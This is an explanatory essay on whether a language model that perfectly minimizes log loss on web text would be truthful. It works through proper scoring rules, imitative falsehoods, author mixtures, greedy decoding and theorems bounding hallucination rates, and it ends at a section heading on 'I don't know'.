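# Whether a perfect minimizer of log loss on web text would be truthful

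## What log loss measures, and what "perfect" and "truthful" mean

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. The companies behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude first train a model to predict an enormous body of writing, much of it from the web, and then train it further to behave as an assistant. The score for the first stage, log loss, depends only on how much probability the model gave to the words that actually came next. The web holds encyclopedias and court records alongside superstitions, hoaxes and honest mistakes, and a model gets the same credit for predicting a false statement as for predicting a true one with the same probability.

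Language models produce false statements in fluent, confident prose. The cause could be log loss itself, the training text, or the fact that no real model predicts text perfectly. Asking whether a model with the lowest possible log loss on web text would be truthful helps separate these causes. The answer depends on which of several meanings we give "lowest possible".

### Log loss

Models handle text in tokens, which are short strings such as a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. For example, one DeepSeek model splits its maker's name into four tokens, D/EEP/SEE/K (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*). Given the tokens so far, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes how models are trained. The developer starts with random parameters (the adjustable numbers inside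 the model), takes a passage, has the model predict each token from the ones before it, computes the loss, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the passage more likely. The developer then repeats this with other passages, hoping that the regularities the model learns will carry over to new text.

Computing the loss takes one line of arithmetic. In the example that Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives, the text is "I really like chocolate". One looks up the probability that the model gave to "chocolate" after "I really like", takes the negative natural logarithm, does the same for the other tokens, and averages:

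log loss = −(1/T) · Σ log p(token t | all earlier tokens), summed over the T tokens of the text.

Log loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for a probability of one half, and 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred. It grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

Now consider text that is partly wrong. Suppose six in ten web passages beginning "If you smash a mirror, you get" continue with "bad luck" and four in ten with "broken glass", and treat each ending as a single token. A model that gives the endings 60% and 40% has an average loss of 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.4 × 0.92, or about 0.67. A second model that gives "bad luck" only 10% and "broken glass" 90% has an average loss of 0.6 × 2.30 + 0.4 × 0.11, or about 1.42. The second model's loss is more than twice as high, even though its probabilities are much closer to the facts about mirrors.

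No other split beats 60/40 on this source. Log loss is what statisticians call a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best only when the forecast equals the true probabilities. "True" here refers to the frequencies with which texts occur. The best achievable loss is 0.67 rather than zero because writers differ, and no predictor can remove that variation.

Log loss is also called cross-entropy, and perplexity is its exponential, so *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, treats them as equivalent. OpenAI published its own figures in November 2026. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a log loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's internal source code, according to *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026). This means it typically gave the token that came next a probability of roughly 37%. *Interpreting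 a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) compares 13 OpenAI models on the same code and finds that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. But code is not web text, and scores also depend on the test data and on how a model splits text into tokens, as *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out. The figures show that loss is still falling, but not how close any model is to the lowest possible loss on web text.

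### From probabilities to statements

A model at the end of the first stage is a base model. It produces text by repeatedly computing the probabilities for the next token, picking a token, and appending it. One way to pick is to draw a token at random according to the probabilities. Another, called greedy decoding, is to always take the most likely token.

The second stage, post-training, is everything developers do to turn a base model into an assistant, whether by showing it examples of good answers or by rewarding good answers (reinforcement learning). Log loss on web text measures only the first stage. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes that the loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage, and that models learn to be honest, among other things, in that later stage. So the question about a perfect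 minimizer is about base models. What it implies for assistants depends on how much post-training can change.

If a base model gives "bad luck" a probability of 60%, that is a correct estimate of how often people write it after certain words, but it is not yet a claim about mirrors. A claim appears only when somebody picks a continuation and a reader takes it as an answer, and the claim can change with the method of picking. Random drawing produces the superstition six times in ten, while greedy decoding produces it every time. If only 45% of the web's continuations gave the superstition and 55% gave the alternative, greedy decoding would never produce it, but random drawing still would nearly half the time.

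The surrounding text matters as well. "A broken mirror brings bad luck" asserts nothing as a line in a novel or a quotation in an article about folklore. Accordingly, when Kalai and colleagues say that an assistant should not output confident falsehoods, they exempt fiction that a user has asked for. A probability distribution over whole texts also determines a distribution over continuations for every opening, so a base model can give one answer after the first half of a medical textbook and another after the first half of a forum post. Calling a base model truthful or untruthful is therefore shorthand for describing the statements it produces when someone puts questions to it in a particular way, picks tokens by a particular rule, and reads the result as an answer.

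### Truthful and honest

Everyday speech runs truthfulness and honesty together. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, keep them apart, and add a third property that links them:

- Truthful: for every statement S, if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: for every S, if the system states S, then it believes S.
- Undeluded: for every S, if the system believes S, then S is true.

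A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful, because it states only what it believes and believes only what is true. Honesty alone is not enough, since a system that believed and repeated the superstition that breaking a mirror brings bad luck would be perfectly honest but not truthful.

Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness to honesty as the standard for AI, partly because one can check truthfulness by comparing a statement with the world. Checking honesty requires some account of what a system believes, and they thought it unclear what beliefs, if any, one could ascribe to a model like GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020. They also worry that if training rewards both honesty and some useful falsehood, a system can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood. Belief is especially hard to establish for a base model because its probabilities describe text. A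 high probability on a sentence is therefore weak evidence that the model believes it, in whatever sense a model believes anything. Evidence that some internal state of a model tracks truth would bear on its honesty, which is a separate matter from whether its statements are true.

The definition of truthfulness is deliberately narrow. It does not require a system to volunteer information or be helpful, so a system that states nothing satisfies it. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) apply the definition this way in *TruthfulQA*, a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions. They count abstentions such as "No comment" and "I don't know" as truthful, even when the model might be able to produce the right answer. Because a model could pass by abstaining on every question, they also score how informative the answers are. They require a claim to be literally true of the real world, so "Libras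 have friendly personalities" counts as false even if it is standard within astrology.

A program can easily be perfectly truthful by printing "I don't know" in response to everything. But web writers seldom respond that way, so the program's log loss would be terrible. The interesting question is how truthful a model is when it must also predict text well.

### What a perfect minimizer could be

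The source of web text is all the people and programs that write for the web, with their habits and errors. The data distribution gives the probability that this source produces each possible text, true or false. Training text is a finite sample from that distribution.

In the most natural reading, a perfect minimizer has the lowest possible log loss over the whole data distribution. A short, standard proof shows that this population minimizer equals the data distribution, and the 60/40 mirror model is a small example of it. It is exactly as truthful as its source in each context. It nearly always gets a matter right in settings where writers do, and if six in ten writers repeat a superstition, a random draw from it repeats the superstition six times in ten. Kalai and colleagues note that it would make no errors if trained on a source without errors, but that reaching this optimum would take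 a prohibitive amount of training data.

A "perfect minimizer" could instead mean the model with the lowest loss on the training text itself, the training-set minimizer. This model just stores the sample. Suppose the sample is a thousand different documents of a thousand tokens each. The training-set minimizer gives each document a probability of one in a thousand, for a loss of log 1000, or about 6.9, per document and 0.007 per token. The population minimizer would almost certainly have a higher loss on those documents, because it also assigns probability to other things people might have written. The training-set minimizer gives any document outside the sample a probability of zero, so its loss there is infinite. Developers therefore report log loss on held-out text, which they have kept out of training. The training-set minimizer is truthful wherever its documents are, but it can't answer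 a question that none of them contains.

Real models are neither of these. In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on an MIT lecture by Adam Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) contrast a perfectly trained model with one that has learned nothing and always answers "I don't know". Neither makes errors if the source has none. A model with finite training data falls between the two and will probably say false things, because it has to generalize from a limited sample, usually with a limited number of parameters. For such a model, "perfect" can only mean having the lowest expected loss on new text that its sample and size allow.

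Statements generated from the best available forecast can still be false. Suppose a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training text, and text about birthdays usually names a date. A learner with no other clue does best by spreading most of its probability over the calendar. A date drawn from that forecast is wrong 364 times in 365, even if no writer ever made the mistake. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove a similar general result for arbitrary facts, in which the number of singletons (facts that appear exactly once in the training data) sets the error rate even when all of the text is true.

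### Kinds of falsehood, and calibration

Lin and colleagues distinguish two possible causes of a model's false answers. The first is that the model has not learned the training distribution well enough. For example, GPT-3 answered 14,812 when asked for 1241 × 123, which is 152,643. The second is that the training objective favors the false answer. They call this kind of answer an imitative falsehood, meaning a false statement that is likely in the model's training distribution. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck, which many people have written.

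Hallucination is the broader and more popular word. Kalai and colleagues use it for plausible falsehoods that a model generates. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the birthday is in autumn. Some authors reserve "hallucination" for output with no basis in the training text, which would exclude the mirror answer. Under the wider definition the mirror answer is a hallucination too, and an imitative falsehood is a hallucination that comes from what people wrote.

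Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The usual illustration, which Kalai and colleagues take from the statistician Philip Dawid, is a weather forecaster. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability the forecaster uses. Calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. Where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every day is calibrated but does not distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

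A language model's probabilities can be calibrated about text or about truth. A base model is calibrated about text if, among the tokens it gives 60%, about 60% come next. It is calibrated about truth if, among the answers it gives 60%, about 60% are correct. The mirror model, with its 60/40 split, is perfectly calibrated about text, but it gives 60% to a false answer. The two kinds of calibration agree when writers' answers are right as often as the probabilities imply, which is an assumption about the source of the text.

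### Three diagnoses

The evidence on why models say false things bears on three hypotheses, more than one of which may be true. It is especially hard to separate the effect of the objective from that of the text, because the model that minimizes expected log loss favors a false statement only where the source text contains it. Experiments can still vary one while holding the other fixed.

One hypothesis is that language models make false statements because log loss rewards matching what people write, including their errors. If so, predicting the same text better will not make a model more truthful, and developers have to reward something other than prediction.

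One hypothesis is that prediction is a sound objective and models are untruthful because of flaws in their training text. If so, developers could keep log loss and get truthful models by filtering, correcting or labelling that text.

The remaining possible cause of falsehoods is the combination of finite data, limited models and imperfect training. If this is the main cause, falsehoods should become less common as log loss falls toward its minimum, and until then a model needs to abstain or look things up when it hasn't learned the answer in training.

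The hypotheses also imply different effects of scale. Lin and colleagues expected larger models, which fit their training distribution more closely, to make fewer errors like the multiplication one and more like the mirror one.

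## Proof that the best predictor reproduces the falsehoods in its text

Lin and colleagues' expectation about larger models rests on the short proof that the population minimizer equals the data distribution, errors included.

### The proof

Write P(x) for the probability that the source produces a text x, and Q(x) for the probability that the model gives it. The model's expected log loss is

L(Q) = Σ P(x) · [−log Q(x)],

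where the sum runs over all possible texts. Since −log Q(x) equals −log P(x) + log [P(x)/Q(x)], the loss splits into two sums:

L(Q) = Σ P(x) · [−log P(x)] + Σ P(x) · log [P(x)/Q(x)].

The sum on the left is the entropy of the source, H(P), which measures how unpredictable the text is and does not depend on the model. The sum on the right is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(P‖Q), which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the source's. So L(Q) = H(P) + KL(P‖Q). *Toward a Theory of Tokenization in LLMs* (2024) derives this decomposition in the same way.

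We still need to show that the divergence is never negative. For any positive number u, the natural logarithm of u is at most u − 1, and the two are equal only when u is 1. Putting Q(x)/P(x) in place of u, for every text the source can produce, gives

−KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log [Q(x)/P(x)] ≤ Σ [Q(x) − P(x)] ≤ 0,

because the P(x) add up to one and the Q(x) to at most one. The divergence is therefore zero or more, and it is zero only if Q(x) = P(x) for every text. Any other model has a higher loss.

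Real models predict tokens rather than whole documents, but this makes no difference to the optimum. The probability of a document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so its logarithm is a sum:

log Q(t₁ … t_T) = log Q(t₁) + log Q(t₂ | t₁) + … + log Q(t_T | t₁ … t_T−1).

Some researchers have blamed hallucination on token-by-token prediction, since a model may begin a sentence that has no true ending. Kalai and Vempala answer that minimizing log loss on each token is the same objective as minimizing it on whole documents. If models do get stuck in this way, the cause is limited computation, not the statistics of the objective. Saunshi, Malladi and Arora state the result for single words in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020). The unique minimizer gives each possible next word its true conditional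 probability after every context that occurs in the source.

The minimum loss in this decomposition is the entropy of web text, which is unknown, so nobody knows how close today's models are to it. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) calls the divergence "excess entropy" and points out that the loss on a given word does not show how much of it is excess. Finding out would require asking people what other words could have come next.

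### The cost of being more truthful than the text

In the mirror example, most continuations stated the superstition. Suppose instead that 60% of the continuations after some question state the truth and 40% state a popular myth. The table gives the expected loss in nats (the unit of log loss when the logarithm is natural) for models that put different probabilities on the truth and the rest on the myth.

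| Probability given to the truth | Expected loss (nats) | Excess over the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.754 | 0.081 |
| 60% | 0.673 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.778 | 0.105 |
| 95% | 1.229 | 0.556 |
| 99% | 1.848 | 1.175 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite |

The model that matches the text has the lowest loss. A model that assigns the truth 95% probability does much worse, because the myth appears four times in ten and the model gives it only 5%. A model that assigns the myth zero probability has infinite loss, even if only one writer in a million repeats the myth. Log loss therefore penalizes a model for being more truthful than its text. In this example, the penalty for being 20 points more truthful than the text is slightly larger than for being 20 points less truthful.

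The calculation does not depend on the 60% answer being true, so the same numbers apply to the mirror example, where the superstition is the 60% answer.

The penalty is large on the token where the true and false versions diverge, but small as a share of the total loss. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) gives the excess loss per token as the divergence over a whole text divided by its length. If each thousand-token document contains one such claim, a model that gives the truth 95% instead of 60% has an average loss only 0.0006 nats per token above the minimum. Training still pushes the model toward 60% on that token, but a model could be very close to the lowest possible loss and still be noticeably more or less truthful than its text.

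### What a proper score elicits

The theory of scoring rules is much older than language models. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), it became a principled way of assessing forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology during the 1970s. Gneiting and Raftery gave the general characterization in *Strictly proper scoring rules, prediction, and estimation* (2007). They describe strictly proper rules, of which log loss is a classic example, as encouraging the forecaster to be honest, because announcing anything other than what she believes lowers her expected score.

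Log loss rewards honest forecasts of whatever event it scores. For a weather forecaster that event might be rain, but for a language model it is somebody writing a particular token next, so log loss encourages the model to be honest about what people will write, not about the world. If an editor pays a forecaster by log score to predict what tomorrow's newspapers will print about the weather, the forecaster earns the most by predicting the newspapers' mistakes too. Her forecasts are still honest reports of what she expects to read.

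Replacing log loss with another scoring rule doesn't help, because a rule that takes only the forecast and the next piece of text as inputs cannot favor a statement for being true. The Brier score, which uses squared differences instead of logarithms, is also strictly proper, so its optimum in the example is again 60/40. Other rules move the optimum, but toward the majority. The linear score is the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Gneiting and Raftery show that it is not proper, since it encourages forecasters to exaggerate the probability of the most likely outcome. In the example, a model would maximize it by giving 100% to the truth, or to the myth if the myth had the 60%.

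A model that predicts text well can still generate false statements. In an example from Kalai and Vempala, a phone keyboard predicts well when it suggests "sandwich" or "salad" after "tuna", but if we use the same probabilities to generate sentences about what a named woman had for lunch last Tuesday, nearly all of them will be false.

### Text as a mixture of authors

The 60/40 split is an average over people with different habits. If x is the text so far, y is a continuation and i is a possible author, the data distribution is

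P(y | x) = Σ P(i | x) · P_i(y | x), summed over the authors i.

Here P_i(y | x) is the probability that author i would continue x with y, and P(i | x) is the probability that author i wrote x. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula of this form. By Bayes' rule, the weight P(i | x) is proportional to how common author i is, times how likely author i was to write x.

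Suppose half of all writers are careful and state the truth 90% of the time, and the other half are credulous and state it 30% of the time. Without any clue about the author, the probability that a passage states the truth is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 60%. Now suppose the passage begins with a reference to a medical journal, which careful writers include eight times as often as credulous ones. The probability that the author is careful rises to 8/9, and the probability of the truth rises to 83%. If the passage begins instead with a phrase that credulous writers use eight times as often, the probability of the truth falls to 37%. A perfect predictor correctly gives all three probabilities, and no clue about the author can raise the probability of the truth above 90%, the rate for careful writers.

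The formula also implies that false statements will cluster, because a document usually has a single author. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives the example of a model that is continuing the words "The best evidence that rutabagas are" and happens to sample "sentient". To keep predicting well, the model must then infer what else a person with that opinion would say. One unlucky sample can therefore lead the model to write the rest of the text as a deluded author would.

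Andreas tested the idea on a small scale by training a network on 10,000 short articles from an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors accepted one set of propositions, a third accepted a different set, and a third accepted both sets, even where they contradicted each other. The articles did not say who wrote them, but a simple classifier identified the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state midway through a new article. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for one type of author, the network produced that type's propositions 89% of the time.

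Whether large models do the same with truthful and untruthful authors is less certain. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) contrasts two views. On the classic view, a model tends to produce whichever statement is most frequent. On the view the paper proposes, the model infers from the context whether the author belongs to a cluster of generally truthful writers, and answers accordingly. The researchers could predict from a model's internal state, before it began its answer, whether the answer would be truthful, and they did so better than by guessing but far from reliably. The mixture formula is compatible with both views, because the best forecast of the next statement is its overall frequency when there are no clues about the author, and its frequency among the people likely to be writing when there are. Developers can try to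 supply such clues by making a prompt resemble the opening of a reliable document.

### Contexts that nobody writes

The proof applies only to contexts with a probability above zero. The loss is an average over the text that occurs, so a model's predictions after a context that never occurs do not affect the loss.

In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) used an artificial language to show that models with the same minimal loss can respond differently to text that breaks the rules of their training data. Every valid string in the language obeys two rules: it has as many a's as b's, and no a comes after a b. The researchers trained a model on valid strings, then gave it openings such as "abaa", which break the second rule. The model completed 43.7% of them so that the counts still matched. The researchers also trained two more models with an additional training signal, which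 was helpful for one and harmful for the other. All three models reached the same minimal loss on held-out valid strings, but they differed widely in how often they matched the counts after a broken opening. Reizinger and colleagues attribute the 43.7% to inductive biases, meaning the tendency of an architecture and a training method to favor some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

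People can type anything, so few openings on the web have zero probability, and if every opening has some probability, the optimum is unique again. But a model that is only nearly optimal can still be badly wrong after a rare opening. Suppose an opening occurs in one document in a billion, and the people who write it then state the truth 99% of the time, while the model states it 1% of the time. This raises the model's expected loss per document by about 4.5 billionths of a nat, which no test would detect. Reizinger and colleagues prove a related result about learning from examples in a prompt. They show that for any gap in loss, however small, some model within that gap of the source lacks an ability the source has.

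People ask models questions in forms that web writers seldom use. Log loss hardly constrains the answers in such contexts, so a model with an excellent loss might be much less or much more truthful than the people who wrote its training text. The outcome depends on how the model generalizes, which the proof does not cover.

Limits on the model also weaken the result. Most language models compute next-token probabilities from a list of numbers much shorter than the vocabulary. Saunshi and colleagues show that the best such model is guaranteed to match the source only on certain weighted sums of these probabilities, not on each individual probability.

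### Sampling and greedy decoding

So far we have assumed that the model samples its answers from its probabilities. With greedy decoding, the result depends on how the errors are spread.

Suppose 35% of writers answer a question correctly and the other 65% split evenly over ten different falsehoods, so that each falsehood has 6.5%. A model that matches the text and samples from its predictions is right 35% of the time. With greedy decoding it is always right, because the truth is the most common answer. Greedy decoding is always wrong if a single myth is more common than the truth, whether the myth has a majority, as in the mirror example, or only 36% against the truth's 35%.

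Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when a model can outperform everyone it imitates. They assume that these people (the "experts") all respond to the same inputs equally often. An exact imitator that draws at random then performs at the experts' average, so it can't beat the best of them. Lowering the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities before it draws a token, can let it do so. As the temperature approaches zero, the model almost always picks the most probable token, which Zhang and colleagues prove amounts to a majority vote among the experts. The vote beats the best expert if, for example, each expert is reliable on a different part of the subject and guesses at random elsewhere.

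Their experiment used chess, where skill is easy to measure. They trained models with 50 million parameters on games from the website Lichess, excluding all games by players above a certain rating. With cutoffs of 1000 and 1300, the models played at a rating of about 1500 when the temperature was near zero. The improvement came mostly from a small number of positions in which low temperature made a much better move likelier, as one would expect if blunders at critical moments differ from player to player. But a model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training games were not diverse enough, and they found less variety in the moves that these players chose in common positions. Stronger players may share more of their mistakes, and low temperature can't remove a mistake that most players make because it favors the most common move.

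Abreu and colleagues extended this to statements of fact. They invented a world of fictional people and places and had simulated experts write paragraphs about it. Each expert knew only 20% of the facts and got the rest wrong independently of the others. After training on the output of 100 such experts, a model answered more than 80% of questions correctly with greedy decoding, but only close to 20% at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

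Errors are often not independent, though. Abreu and colleagues point out that people outside a field often share misconceptions about it, in which case a vote does not reliably help. Popular myths are the clearest example of shared error, and imitative falsehoods consist of such myths. Greedy decoding should therefore remove many careless mistakes but entrench the most popular misconceptions.

Greedy decoding can also produce a myth when most writers state the truth, if they word the truth in different ways. Suppose 60% of writers state the truth, split equally among three phrasings that begin with different words, while the other 40% repeat the myth in one stock phrase. Each true phrasing has a probability of only 20%, so greedy decoding picks the myth.

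Even without a vote, an imitator can outperform its authors if they tend to write about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of legal and medical questions, each scores 60%. If the lawyer writes only about law and the doctor only about medicine, a model that imitates them exactly scores 90%. This is consistent with the result of Zhang and colleagues because the two authors no longer respond to the same inputs. Abreu and colleagues call this skill selection and prove that, for two authors, it requires a positive association between who is likelier to write on a question and who is better at answering it. The web probably meets this condition for law and medicine but may well fail to meet it for conspiracy theories, since believers have more reason than anyone else to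 write about them.

In both cases the true answer already exists somewhere in the text. Abreu and colleagues also describe a third route, in which a model combines facts that no single author knew all of. The test questions for this route never occur in training, so minimizing the loss does not guarantee the right answer. Success depends on the model's bias toward simple, reusable rules over memorized answers.

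### Does better prediction make a model more truthful?

Evans and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to predict how larger models would behave. GPT-3 repeats common misconceptions, and they think this probably happens because it is good at predicting text, which is what its training rewards. A larger version would predict text even better. Since that text contains many false statements, it would say false things in the same contexts. They conclude that language modeling without modifications is unlikely to produce truthful AI, though they call the argument speculative. Like Lin and colleagues, they don't apply the argument to mistakes in arithmetic.

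Better prediction moves a model toward the truthfulness of its text, so it makes the model less truthful only if the model starts out more truthful than the text. In the 60/40 example, a model predicts better whether it moves to 60% from 95%, becoming less truthful, or from 30%, becoming more truthful. Lin and colleagues found that the largest models were generally the least truthful on questions chosen to attract misconceptions. On most subjects, though, small models are wrong far more often than the people who write about those subjects, so the proof implies that truthfulness will rise as prediction improves and level off at the rate in the text.

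The best reply comes from Evans and colleagues themselves, who expect larger models to develop a better implicit understanding of what makes statements true, including evidence, arguments and proofs. If a prompt or further training could fully exploit that understanding, the result might be impressively truthful. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made a bolder version of the point after the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested in an interview that a model trained to predict human text could match people but not surpass them. Sutskever answered that you could ask a sufficiently capable model what a person of great insight and wisdom would do, even if no such person exists.

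In terms of the mixture formula, the reply is to choose a context x that shifts the weight onto reliable authors. This works, and is consistent with the proof, as long as such authors exist and have a recognizable way of writing. A perfect minimizer will then be as truthful as they are. Sutskever's prompt instead describes an imaginary sage. People of ordinary wisdom wrote the web passages that claim to give the words of a wise and insightful person, many of them for novels and advertisements. The population minimizer would continue the prompt as those passages continue. To give a better answer than any of their authors would, a model has to depart from the data distribution or be given a context so rare that the loss barely constrains its answer. Sutskever may still be right about real models, which are not perfect minimizers, but that would be because of how they generalize, and a lower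 log loss would not by itself guarantee it.

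## Why true training text does not prevent false output

In the examples so far, a perfect predictor stated a falsehood only where writers had stated it first. Now suppose every document in the source is true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that neither the population minimizer nor the training-set minimizer would then make errors.

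Real models lie between these extremes and make errors. Suppose the training text gives the birthdays of many people, but three in ten new statements about birthdays concern people who do not appear in it. The population minimizer gives the right dates for these people, and the training-set minimizer never produces statements about them. A model that generalizes has to give such statements some probability, since they will occur, but nothing in its training text distinguishes the true dates from the false ones.

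### Judging a statement and generating one

Kalai and colleagues turn this into a theorem by comparing generation with an easier task, judging whether a given text is valid. They divide a finite set of plausible texts into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors, where every error contains at least one falsehood. The source of the training text produces only valid texts. In the "is-it-valid" problem, a classifier must label a text as valid or as an error. Half the time the text comes from the source, and half the time it is a random member of E. Any language model can be used as the classifier by labeling a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors.

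The theorem relates the model's mistakes as a classifier to its mistakes as a writer:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

The error rate is the probability that a text sampled from the model is in E. The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more erroneous texts than valid ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to texts above the threshold and the probability that the source produces one of those texts.

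The proof handles the texts above and below the threshold separately. Each error above the threshold is shown to the classifier with probability 1/(2|E|), so it adds that much to the misclassification rate. The model generates the same error with probability greater than 1/|E|, so it adds more than 1/|E| to the error rate. Above the threshold, the model therefore generates errors at least twice as often as the classifier misclassifies them.

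Below the threshold, the misclassified texts are the valid ones. If the source produces texts from this region with probability b, they add b/2 to the misclassification rate. The model must place at least b − δ of its probability in the same region. The valid texts there have a total model probability of at most |V|/|E|, since there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest of the model's probability in the region falls on errors.

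In a small example, the only plausible texts are the 365 possible statements of one stranger's birthday. A learner with no information about the birthday gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so it labels every statement an error. It is right about all the false dates and wrong about the true one, which gives a misclassification rate of one half. No text is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the actual rate of 364/365 also rounds to 99.7%.

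A model can avoid errors only if δ, its calibration error, is large. The training-set minimizer puts all its probability on documents in the sample. If the source produces something outside the sample 30% of the time, δ is 30%, which cancels the errors that the bound would otherwise require. A program that always prints "I don't know" has a δ close to one if writers rarely write that. Whether a model trained on log loss must make errors therefore depends on whether it could be this badly calibrated.

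### Why log loss keeps the miscalibration term small

Take a trained model, multiply the probability of every text above the threshold by a number s, and rescale all the probabilities so that they again add up to one. Write T for the set of texts above the threshold, P(T) for the probability that the source gives this set, and Q(T) for the probability that the model gives it. The expected loss changes by

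−P(T) · log s + log [1 + (s − 1) · Q(T)].

The slope of this expression at s = 1 is Q(T) − P(T), which equals δ up to sign. So if δ is not zero, some small rescaling lowers the loss, and the model was not at a minimum.

Suppose the model places 80% of its probability above the threshold, while only 70% of real text falls there. Multiplying the probabilities above the threshold by 0.58 corrects the mismatch and lowers the expected loss by 0.028 nats per document. For a thousand-token document, that is 0.00003 nats per token, too little to notice in a model's overall score. A good score is therefore no evidence that δ is small. Kalai and colleagues argue that training will produce the correction because it is simple, so they restrict the argument to models "powerful enough to approximate such simple rescaling." They do not prove that transformers, the networks behind today's language models,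 meet this condition, though base models tend to be well calibrated on multiple-choice questions.

A small δ is also a weak requirement, because a model that gave every plausible text the same probability would have a δ of zero without having learned anything. The calibration here concerns whole statements, not tokens. Kalai and Vempala illustrate the difference with trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it and were standard in the 1980s and 1990s. These models are naturally calibrated on words, yet hallucination was not a major problem for them because they mostly produced gibberish.

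### Facts that appear exactly once

The theorem implies more errors on subjects where statements are harder to classify as correct or incorrect, such as birthdays, which follow no rule a model could learn. Spelling does follow learnable patterns, so models seldom misspell words. Kalai and Vempala make the same point about inequalities such as 572 < 120,523, which a learner who has worked out the rule can recognize as true even if no document has ever contained it.

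For facts that follow no rule, the misclassification rate depends on how often the model will encounter a fact that was not in its training text. Alan Turing found a way to estimate this frequency from the training text alone. If one training example is removed, its fact will be missing from the rest only if it was a singleton, meaning a fact that appeared exactly once. The share of training examples that are singletons therefore estimates how often the next example will contain a new fact.

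The singleton share is a fraction of examples, not of people. Suppose that out of ten examples, six give Einstein's birthday, two give Marie Curie's, and the other two each give a different private citizen's birthday. The singleton share is two in ten, although half of the four people appear only once.

The theorem for arbitrary facts assumes that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others. The source either gives that answer or abstains. Let s be the singleton share, N the number of training examples, and m the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. Then with a probability of at least 99%, whatever the learning algorithm,

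error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

With a million examples, a singleton share of 30% and 364 wrong dates per person, the term 2/m is 0.5% and the term with N is 11.8%. Subtracting both from 30% gives an error rate of at least 17.7% minus δ. Kalai and colleagues also construct a perfectly calibrated learner whose error rate is at most s − s/(M + 1) + 13/√N, where M is the largest number of wrong answers to any question. The table gives both bounds for a singleton share of 30%.

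| Training examples | Lower bound, before subtracting δ | Upper bound for the calibrated learner |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | none (the formula is negative) | 34.0% |
| 1 million | 17.7% | 31.2% |
| 100 million | 28.0% | 30.0% |

Both bounds approach the singleton share as the sample grows. The constants are the same in the 2025 and 2026 versions of the theorem and come from the proof technique. According to the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the 35, for example, is 6 ln 300 rounded up. The main step of the proof there is that the learner's output can't depend on the answers to questions it never saw, so those answers can be treated as if they were drawn after training. The expected misclassification rate on each such question is then exactly one half.

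Kalai and Vempala's original 2023 bound has the same general form. At 99% confidence it subtracts 7/√N for sampling, which is much less than the later version does, but it also subtracts 300 times the ratio of true statements to false ones. The second term hardly matters for what somebody ate for lunch, because false combinations of food, place and day vastly outnumber the true ones. For birthdays the ratio is 1/364, so the term is 82% and the bound is useless when the singleton share is 30%. The later theorem reduces this term to 2/364 and also covers prompts and abstentions, which the original left out.

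Collecting more text does not necessarily lower the singleton share. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many distributions with a long tail of rare items, a constant fraction of items appears exactly once however large the sample grows. Developers also remove duplicate documents from their training text, which can leave more facts appearing only once. But the capitals of most countries appear many times, so the theorem does not imply that models will get them wrong, and Kalai and colleagues observe that models rarely do.

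### Adding "I don't know" to the text

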